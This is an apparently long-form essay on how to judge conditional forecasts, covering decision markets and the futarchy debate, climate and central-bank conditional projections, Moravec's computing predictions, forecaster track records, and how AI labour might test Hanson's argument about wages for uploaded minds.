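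We can learn very little from two scores. If Y follows X 20% of the time, a forecaster who always says 20% is better than one who always says 30%. But after two scored forecasts, the worse forecaster will be ahead if Y has happened at least once, which has a 36% chance. The better forecaster's expected lead would be twice as large as the typical effect of luck after about 250 scored forecasts. If each condition has only a 2% chance of being met, each forecaster would have to make about 12,500 forecasts to get that many scored.

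### An annulment rule in practice

The Metaculus question *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* is about whether emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. If no human-level digital intelligence, emulated or otherwise, arrives before 2060, the question resolves as "Ambiguous" and nobody gets a score. Until October 2018, the rules were that it would resolve as "no" in that case.

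The edit changed which probability people had to give. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 2% chance that emulation would arrive first by 2060, a 58% chance that another kind of AI would, and a 40% chance that neither would arrive. Her answer should have been 2% before the edit and 3.3% after it (0.02 / 0.60). Anyone who forecast before the edit and never returned had answered a different question.

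The two rules give more similar results as the condition becomes more likely. If there is now a 95% chance that one of the technologies will arrive in time, a conditional forecast of 1% corresponds to an unconditional forecast of 0.95%.

Some questions don't make clear what happens to bets if the condition fails. Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* is a small play-money market. Its written rules state when "yes" wins but don't guarantee a refund if AGI arrives first. Daniel Eth, who has published research on brain emulation, estimated in the comments a 1% chance of an upload before both AGI and 2053, and a 40% chance of no AGI by 2053. By his estimates, the market's price should have been about 2.5% (0.01 / 0.40) if AGI cancels the bets, or about 1% if AGI makes "no" the winner, but it was 38%.

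### Conditional markets

In a prediction market, people trade tickets like these, and the price is roughly the probability that the traders as a group give to an event. A conditional market also refunds trades if its condition, X, is not met. As Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) explains, a trader in a conditional market needs no opinion about whether X will happen, only about what will follow if it does.

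Without a conditional market, people have to infer P(Y|X) from ordinary prices. The same post gives an example from an election in Maine. After a scandal, the market's probability that the candidate Graham Platner would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and the probability of a Democratic win rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point rise by the 87-point rise suggests that the Democrats' chances were about 10 points better without him. This assumes that the scandal affected the election only by making him more likely to leave. If it also hurt the party, the true gain from replacing him was larger.

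Another design avoids refunds. Hanson's slides, *Conditional Markets*, show how to divide a dollar into four tickets, one for each combination of whether troops move and whether there is a war. Exactly one ticket pays out. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) recommends this type of market, in which P(Y|X) is the price of "X and Y" divided by the price of X. For an unlikely condition, however, this means dividing one very small price by another. If X costs 5 cents and "X and Y" costs 1 cent, the conditional probability is 20%, but a one-cent rise in the price of "X and Y" doubles it to 40%.

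### Why prices can stay wrong

A market price is only as good as the incentive to correct it. Suppose a refundable ticket costs 20 cents and a trader is sure that it is worth 40. If X happens, she will double her money on average, but if X has a 5% chance, she will usually just get her 20 cents back. Her expected profit is

P(X) × (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.20 = 0.05 × 1 = 5%.

If the market doesn't settle until 2060, that is a 5% return over 34 years. A savings account paying 4% a year would nearly quadruple her money in that time. A price could therefore stay at half what it should be for decades, even if plenty of people noticed.

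*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an essay from the site's newsletter, raises this objection to long-term conditional markets in general. The objection may help explain the 38% price for an upload before 2053. Suppose that market used dollars and gave refunds. A trader who agreed with Eth could bet on "no" for 62 cents. If the bet stood, she would get back 97.5 cents on average, but only in 2053, a return of about 1.7% a year from 2026. If AGI arrived first, she would earn nothing. Paying interest on stakes would help compensate traders for waiting, but it wouldn't make the condition any more likely.

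Refunds also make it cheap to distort a thin market, one with few traders and little money. Someone who spends $10,000 pushing up the price of a ticket whose condition has a 2% chance of being met will get all of it back 98% of the time, so their expected loss is at most $200. Hanson has long argued that manipulation isn't a serious problem, because manipulators offer easy profits to anyone who bets against them. The newsletter counters that other traders may take a long time to correct the price. When the condition is unlikely, their expected profits shrink by the same proportion as the manipulator's expected loss.

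Even a busy and accurate market gives the probability of Y given X, which need not reflect the effect of X on Y. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* illustrates this with forecasts from Claude Opus 5, an AI model. They put the chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion of damage at 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing frontier AI training, and at 8% if it didn't. The gap came from the model's assumption that Congress would pass such a law so quickly only after a terrible shock, which would also make large damages more likely, and not from an expectation that the pause itself would cause disasters. If a market's traders shared that assumption, its prices would be similar, and a politician could easily misread them as a reason to vote against the law.

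### The argument over decision markets

In 1999 Hanson proposed using conditional markets to make decisions. A board could open one market on the company's share price if the chief executive is fired and another on the share price if the chief executive stays, then choose the option with the higher price. Bets on the other option would be cancelled. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy. Voters would decide what outcomes they wanted, and market prices would determine the policies.

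In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argued that choosing actions by their conditional market prices doesn't work, even if the prices perfectly reflect conditional probabilities. A board may fire its chief executive because it knows about hidden trouble, so the share price conditional on a firing could be low even if the firing itself would help.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily solve this, as Dynomight shows with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. People trade tickets on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads and are refunded if it isn't flipped. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn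 which kind it is before the close. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and the organiser will flip A, so bets on B will be refunded. B's tickets therefore count only if B lands heads, and P(heads | the organiser flips B) is 100%.

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this as a real market and promised to reveal coin B's nature a day before the close. The price of B soon rose to 90%. This was a good test of Dynomight's reasoning about traders, though traders betting on real policies are seldom promised that they will learn the answer before the market closes.

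Dynomight also proved that no other payment rule can fix the problem if bets are cancelled whenever the final price is too low. Suppose two traders agree about everything that would happen in the cases where the bets stand, and disagree only about the cases where they are cancelled. Any payment rule gives both traders the same expected profit from any bet, so they will bet the same way despite having different beliefs about the policy. This is the same problem as with forecasters A and B, except that the market's own price now determines whether the condition fails.

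Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepting that the coin prices are badly biased and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He had discussed this "decision selection bias" since 1999. He thinks organisers can usually avoid it by announcing a decision just before they make it and by letting people with inside information trade.

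Dynomight had a harder version in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that the organiser reveals coin B's nature. The revelation has an even chance of coming before the close, so it spares traders from half of the cases in which B is the tails coin. The fair price of B before any revelation is

0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5) ≈ 0.74,

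which is still well above A's 60 cents, right up to the decision. Hanson's remedy is to hold a separate market just before each moment when the organiser might decide, with three options: flip A, flip B or wait. No information can then arrive between the price and the decision.

By this point the two largely agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about how often real decisions resemble the coins. Hanson's remedies suit a board that votes on a known date and whose members are willing to trade, but they work less well for a government whose ministers rely on secret briefings and can change their minds at any time. Dynomight would still treat conditional market prices like any other correlation, as one piece of evidence among several.

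Manifold's users also tested a decision market by letting it choose their moves in a rock-paper-scissors match against a user called Tumbles, which they won 4–3. Random moves would have had an even chance of winning, so the result is almost no evidence that such markets make good decisions.

### Why honest incentives require chance

Economists and computer scientists had already found a related problem that arises even without new information. In an example from the 2014 article by Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to make a profit according to its decision market. The market currently puts the chance of a profit at two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third.

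If she says so, the company will choose wind. Her correction to the solar forecast will never be scored, and she will earn nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. But if she corrects the solar forecast and also lies that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar. She can then expect a reward of 2/9 of a point, on a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, for steering the company towards the investment she considers worse.

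In their earlier paper on decision markets, Chen and colleagues solve this by having the company choose at random, with odds that may strongly favour the better option, and then divide the expert's score by the probability of the option it chose. Suppose it chooses wind 95% of the time and solar 5%. The expert's score for solar is multiplied by 20, but she has only a 5% chance of receiving it, so the expected reward for her correction is 0.05 × 20 × 2/9 = 2/9. It would be the same if solar had a 50% chance. She therefore has no reason to influence the choice, and she does best by being honest about both options.

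They also proved that such incentives for honesty are possible only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the company would never choose solar, two experts who disagreed only about solar would get the same reward for the same report, so no rule could make honesty the single best policy for both. Their guarantee covers only one forecast at a time, so an expert who trades repeatedly might still mislead others early and profit from correcting them later.

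*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that randomising sometimes forces the decision-maker to choose an option with a worse forecast. Making such choices rarer increases the possible payments, because the score for an option with a 0.1% chance of being chosen has to be multiplied by 1,000. Chen and colleagues' 2014 article describes how a decision-maker can avoid randomising by asking one expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast for each option. This can lead to a good decision, but it doesn't produce a probability for every option.

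Randomising some decisions can also make a conditional market measure causal effects. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes refunding every bet 99.9% of the time and letting the decision-maker use the prices freely in those cases. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for.) In the other 0.1% of cases, the bets stand and the option is chosen at random. No hidden factor can then influence both the choice and the outcome, so the price shows the effect of the decision.

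Traders would have little reason to research a question if their bets had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of counting. According to the post, a sponsor could make up for this by offering a subsidy 1,000 times as large, since the sponsor would nearly always get it back. One commenter suggested running 1,000 markets at once and letting traders use the same money in all of them, because only one will count. Others replied that large sums would sit idle instead of earning interest.

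These methods work for choices that someone can make at random. A charity could draw lots to decide which emulation projects to fund, and traders could bet on what each grant would achieve. Nobody can randomize whether uploading is technically feasible, so a market with that condition can give P(Y|X) at best. To learn the effect of a ban on uploading with these methods, a government would have to be willing to decide at random whether to impose one.

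## How to judge a forecast whose condition has not been met

A refund settles a called-off bet, but it doesn't show whether the forecast was any good, which people may still need to know. For example, if uploading never works, a government worried about other kinds of machine labour might want to use Hanson's reasoning about wages, and would have to decide how far to trust it.

Climate scientists and economists often face a milder version of this problem. They base forecasts on assumptions about emissions or interest rates that later turn out to be partly wrong, but they have developed ways to judge the link between those assumptions and the predicted outcome.

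### Correcting for the inputs

A climate projection depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and on how strongly the climate responds, and only the response is a matter of physics. According to RealClimate (2019), a website run by climate scientists, a model with perfect physics would still have given the wrong temperature if its builders had assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020. Some did assume that, but the actual concentration was a little over 410.

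Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observations. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They left a 2007 projection out of the main analysis because ten years was too short to reveal much.

Each projection faced two tests. The first compared the projected warming with the real warming. The second compared the amount of warming per unit of "forcing", which is the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. Hausfather and colleagues expressed this as the warming that would accompany a doubling of carbon dioxide:

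implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.8 units of extra forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.6°C with 1.2 units. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the implied response is 1.85°C in both cases. The modeller was right about the link and wrong about the emissions.

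A projection passed a test if its difference from the observations could plausibly have been zero, at the usual 95% level. Ten of the 17 passed the first test and 14 passed the second:

| | Passed after correcting for forcing | Failed after correcting for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed on temperature alone** | 9 | 1 |
| **Failed on temperature alone** | 5 | 2 |

The best-known of the five rescued projections comes from a NASA team led by James Hansen, who presented it to Congress in 1988. The scenario the team considered most plausible overestimated warming by about 54%. But it also overestimated the growth in forcing by 27%, mostly because the team expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore about 21% too high (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

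The correction can also expose a forecast that was right by luck. One projection from 1970 got the amount of warming about right because two errors cancelled out, but it failed the second test. Like several others of its time, it left out the delay caused by the oceans absorbing heat, which made its response too strong. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too weak.

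The rise from 10 passes to 14 somewhat overstates the improvement. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. The average score was 0.69 on both tests, so the correction helped some projections and hurt others. The real forcing is uncertain too, which probably makes the second test easier to pass.

The method also does not work when the assumed inputs are too far from the real ones. The NASA team's low-emissions scenario, which had almost no growth in forcing after 2000, failed both tests, although the same model passed the second test with the other two scenarios. Uploading is a more extreme case. Emissions rose, so warming could be divided by forcing, but with no uploads the same calculation would be zero divided by zero.

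### Forecasts on an assumed interest rate

Central banks often forecast growth and inflation on the assumption that interest rates will stay where they are, even when the banks expect to change them. Economists usually judged these forecasts as if the assumption didn't matter. Faust and Wright worked out how to allow for the assumption in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts* (2006).

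Suppose a bank expects to raise its rate from 4% to 5% but publishes a forecast of 3% inflation that assumes the rate stays at 4%. Inflation turns out to be 2.5%. If the bank believes that keeping the rate a point lower would add 0.4 points to inflation, the assumption accounts for 0.4 points of the 0.5-point error, and the forecasters are responsible for only the other 0.1.

Faust and Wright tested whether forecasters had made good use of what they knew. If they had, nothing they knew at the time should help predict their errors, once the assumed interest rate is taken into account. In simplified form,

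error = a × (information the bank had) + b × (assumed rate − expected rate) + luck,

and an efficient forecaster has a equal to zero. The difficulty is that banks rarely publish the rate they expect. One solution is to use the rate that traders in financial markets expected and assume that the bank agreed with them. The other drops that assumption and relies on the rates that actually followed, using statistical methods that need more data.

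They applied both to 85 forecasts by the staff of the US Federal Reserve and 22 by the Bank of England. With the first method, they found evidence that both banks had used information inefficiently. With the second, they found some evidence against the Federal Reserve's short-term growth forecasts. They found none against the Bank of England's, but 22 forecasts may have been too few to reveal any. In several cases, allowing for the assumed interest rate strengthened the evidence against the forecasters, so correcting for a failed condition doesn't only excuse bad forecasts.

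Readers can spot some problems in a forecast before any outcome is known. For example, the Bank of England's forecasts assumed a constant interest rate, yet they tended to show inflation returning to its target within two years. If those forecasts were right, the bank would never have needed to change its rate, but it often did.

Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, took a simpler approach that works when the forecast comes from a statistical model. They gave a seven-variable model of the US economy the interest rates that actually occurred, and used it to forecast up to two years ahead for 1991 to 2007. Because the condition is then correct, any error comes from the model or from chance.

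Clark and McCracken emphasise that a model can be good at unconditional forecasts and bad at conditional ones. The model they tested made inefficient inflation forecasts at all four horizons when it was given the actual interest rates, but at only two when it had to forecast the rates too. A conditional forecast also depends on how surprises in one variable relate to surprises in another. When Clark and McCracken changed that relationship partway through simulations, a standard test of the conditional forecasts detected the change between 12% and 76% of the time, while the same test of the unconditional forecasts had little power to detect it.

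Nobody can rerun a human expert in this way. If she forecast in 2020 what would follow from an upload in 2040, and we now ask what she would have said then about an upload in 2055, everything she has learned since will affect her answer. If she wrote down her reasoning as a calculation, others can rerun the calculation. Hanson's argument about wages comes close, because a reader can put in a new price for computing and see what follows. But Faust and Wright warn that even substantial inefficiency in conditional forecasts could go unnoticed for a long time, and they had dozens of outcomes to work with, whereas a forecast about the first uploads will have at most one.

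### Scoring each claim separately

A forecast with several parts can be partly right. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take ten trillion operations a second. He wrote that if computers kept getting cheaper at the same rate, that much power would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Ten years later, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) summarised the book as forecasting humanlike performance from a $10,000 personal computer in forty years.

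Apart from the different prices, the first version describes how fast a computer would be and the second describes what it could do. To get from one to the other, we need the claim, made by Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". Scoring the claims separately gives a mixed result:

| Claim | How it looked in late 2026 |
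|---|---|
| Computing would keep getting cheaper (the condition) | True; prices fell even faster in the 1990s |
| Ten trillion operations a second would cost $1,000 by 2030 | True, and early; graphics cards for under $1,000 could do this by the late 2010s |
| Ten trillion operations a second are enough to match a brain | Unsettled; Moravec himself later raised the figure tenfold |
| Humanlike machines arrive when computers are powerful and cheap enough (the link) | Partly supported |

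Moravec based the third claim on the retina, the part of the nervous system he thought researchers understood best. He estimated that a computer would need a billion operations a second to do a retina's work, and multiplied by 10,000 to get a figure for the whole brain. In his later account, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he explains that he switched from comparing numbers of neurons to comparing volumes, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this gave 100 trillion operations a second. The date stayed at about 2030 because the price of computing was falling faster than he had expected.

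So the date held even though the estimate behind it changed tenfold, much as the 1970 climate projection held up despite two large errors. If humanlike machines arrive around 2030, that will be only weak evidence that Moravec was right about the brain. His revised figure is still 100,000 times lower than the one Zanichelli and colleagues give for running a human emulation. Both figures could be right, since a machine might do what a brain does without copying every neuron.

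The link between computing power and humanlike AI is the hardest part of the forecast to score. Hardware that met the 1988 figure was cheap by the late 2010s, and no humanlike machine immediately followed, so computing power wasn't sufficient by itself. But AI did improve enormously as developers used more computing power. The leading models of 2026 also need far more than a personal computer. The figures in the memo on emulation and AI imply that each copy needs 8 to 16 data-centre chips. Humanlike machines may still arrive in the decade Moravec forecast, but on much larger hardware than he expected.

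On a plain reading, Moravec's 2010 date was for a $10 million computer with enough power for human-level AI. Some critics treat it as his date for human-level AI itself and count it as a failure. Anyone who scores the forecast as a single claim has to choose between these readings, and the choice largely determines the score.

### Imagining a different history

Some forecasts continue a past pattern without explaining what causes it, so there is no link to examine step by step. Armstrong and colleagues propose testing these forecasts with what they call a counterfactual resiliency check. You imagine that history had gone slightly differently, in plausible ways, and consider whether the pattern would still have held.

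LessWrong's *Counterfactual resiliency* describes two ways a model can fail. In one, the model's inputs stay the same in an imagined history, but the predicted event happens differently. In the other, the event happens the same way, but the inputs have changed enough that the model would have predicted something else.

One of their targets is a model of economic growth that Hanson published in 2008. He treats larger brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions, each followed by faster growth. A blog post on the test, *Non-causal models*, explains that the model's main inputs are the gaps between these revolutions and the growth rates after them. From these Hanson projects another revolution about three centuries after the industrial one, and he expects AI or brain emulation to cause it.

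Armstrong and colleagues argue that the earlier dates could easily have been different. A different climate or geography could have confined early humans to a few regions and changed when hunting and farming spread. The ancient Greeks might have begun a slow industrial revolution, or a shortage of coal in Europe might have delayed the real one. If farming had started 3,000 years later but industry had begun when it did, the gap between them would have been shorter. Hanson's method would then give a different date for the next revolution, although building an AI would be no easier or harder.

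Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, does much better on this test. It is hard to think of a small change to history that would have broken the trend while technological civilisation continued. One possible exception is an economy without free markets, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones. If that was the reason, people who extend the trend are assuming free markets and should say so. Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which covers biological evolution as well as technology, fails the test because a meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years. Armstrong and colleagues find the version limited to computing much more robust.

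The test relies heavily on imagination. A Greek industrial revolution may seem possible only because we overlook some obstacle that would have taken centuries to remove. Hanson could reply that a hidden cause made the dates less flexible than they seem. But he would then have to name the cause, and his critics could look for evidence of it. *Non-causal models* counts this as a success for the test, because it moves the discussion from a bare pattern to explicit assumptions.

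This criticism applies to how fast Hanson expects an economy of uploads to grow and when he expects the next revolution. It doesn't affect his 1994 argument about wages, which spells out its causes. If we imagine a history in which courts refuse to enforce loans to copies, that argument correctly gives a different result, whereas a pattern of dates can't be adjusted in this way.

### Records on nearer questions

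One way to judge a forecast that can't be scored is to look at the forecaster's record on questions that can. The record on AI dates is discouraging. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 dated predictions of AI, and those for dates before 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years among experts and 27 among everyone else (26 overall). More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

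Someone who says every year that AI is 20 years away will eventually be right, so their correct forecast won't show skill. Armstrong and colleagues think the main problem is a lack of feedback. Experts get better at tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, but someone predicting the first human-level AI can't learn from earlier examples.

Credentials can also mislead. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field of AI its name, were leading experts with a careful plan. They expected a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. A sensible reader at the time would have trusted them over the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI. But in 1965 Dreyfus correctly predicted that such optimism would fade, and he explained much of why. He then went too far by suggesting that digital computers might be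 close to their limits.

Kurzweil's scores varied widely depending on who judged his predictions. In a 1999 book, he made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them in random order, accepting anything that had come true by 2011. The volunteers rated about 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest. Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 of 108 predictions (94%) and 127 of 147 (86%).

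Armstrong and colleagues think 42% is impressive because many of the predictions were specific. But we don't know what another well-informed person would have scored by extending the trends of 1999. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that most studies of long-range forecasts also lack a baseline for comparison, which makes it hard to tell whether the questions were difficult. The forecasters' incentives to be accurate were also often weak or unclear.

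The Forecasting Research Institute had a baseline for its 2022 tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some questions had answers due within a few years, and others were about the end of the century. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports on the first 38 questions to be settled.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. They also overestimated some green technology, expecting machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, the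 two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. These rules are of little help in forecasting the first human upload, because there is no trend to extend and predicting no change means predicting that it will never happen.

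The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the settled questions and forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as likely to be worried as inaccurate ones, so we can't settle the dispute by siding with the accurate group. This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant to the long term, and a larger set of answers, due in 2030, may be more useful.

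Even a clear difference in accuracy would mostly have been a difference on unconditional questions. Clark and McCracken found with their economic model that accuracy on unconditional questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on conditional ones. Someone who correctly predicted when AI would win a gold medal in mathematics may not know any better than others what employers would do with it. To judge forecasts about the link, we would want a record of predictions about what follows when a new technology becomes cheap.

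### The verdict on Hanson's claim

Hanson's 1994 forecast that low-paid copies would take over applies only if uploads arrive before human-level AI. By December 2026, nobody had uploaded a human mind, and human-level AI looked likely to come first. If it does, Hanson's condition can never be met. That would neither confirm nor refute his claim, and no future event could directly show what uploads would have done.

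We could still score his expectation that uploads would probably come first. If human-level AI arrives before uploads, that will have been a poor forecast. It should reduce our trust in his judgement about AI research, but it would be only weak evidence about his economics.

Armstrong and colleagues' wider version of the claim, which covers any cheap and easily copied human-level AI, would get a real test. If such an AI arrives and most people lose their jobs, some readers will say that Hanson was right, and if most people keep them, others will say that he was wrong. Both would be scoring a different forecast. But the two forecasts share part of their reasoning, so what happens with AI can be evidence about some steps in Hanson's argument:

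| Step in Hanson's argument | What AI workers could show |
|---|---|
| Investors pay for more copies as long as each earns more than it costs | A good deal, since a company can copy an AI model as easily as an upload |
| Competition between copies brings pay down to their cost | A good deal, if several companies sell equally good AI |
| Nobody effectively stops the copying | Something, though voters may treat software and people differently |
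| A few capable people agree to be copied | Nothing |
| Pay stops falling at the least a copy will accept | Very little, since companies set the price of AI and the model doesn't bargain for a wage |

The contract lawyers in the earlier example earn $150,000 a year. Suppose AI can do all their work for $5,000 a year in computing costs. If several companies offer it and the price of a lawyer's annual output falls to $6,000, the second step in the table has worked as Hanson expected. If only one company has a good enough model and charges $120,000, that isn't evidence against him, because he assumed there would be enough independent sellers to prevent such a price. If the price stays high because the law requires a human lawyer to draft every contract, the result counts against the third step, and the same law might well have stopped uploads too.

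The AI also has to do the whole job. Uploads could do anything their originals could, so human workers would have no safe occupation to move to. An AI that drafts contracts but can't negotiate them might make human lawyers more productive and raise their pay. Economists could try to correct for this as the climate scientists did, by checking whether pay falls most in occupations where AI does the largest share of the work. But warming is roughly proportional to forcing, while pay might rise as AI takes over the first half of a job and collapse when it takes over the rest. Economists who extrapolated from the first half would then wrongly predict that pay would keep rising.

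Some invented figures show how much a fair test could tell us. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Hanson was right about competition between copies. She finds an occupation that AI can do entirely, with several sellers and no legal barriers. If he was right, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the price of the work will fall close to the cost of computing within ten years. If he was wrong, she still puts the chance at 40%, since prices often fall for other reasons. If the price does fall, her confidence in Hanson should rise to

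(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69.

If it doesn't, her confidence should drop to about 14% (0.05 / 0.35). A failure would be more informative than a success because falling prices wouldn't be very surprising even if Hanson was wrong.

His argument about wages is plausible but not yet tested. It relies on ordinary economic reasoning, and Caplan's objections mostly concern other parts of his scenario. His predictions about the speed of growth have much weaker support, and his expectation that uploads would come first looks wrong. Anyone who plans to use AI as evidence about his other predictions should write down beforehand which occupations count as a fair test and how far prices would have to fall. Otherwise, supporters and critics alike can dismiss any result they dislike by pointing out that AI models aren't uploads.
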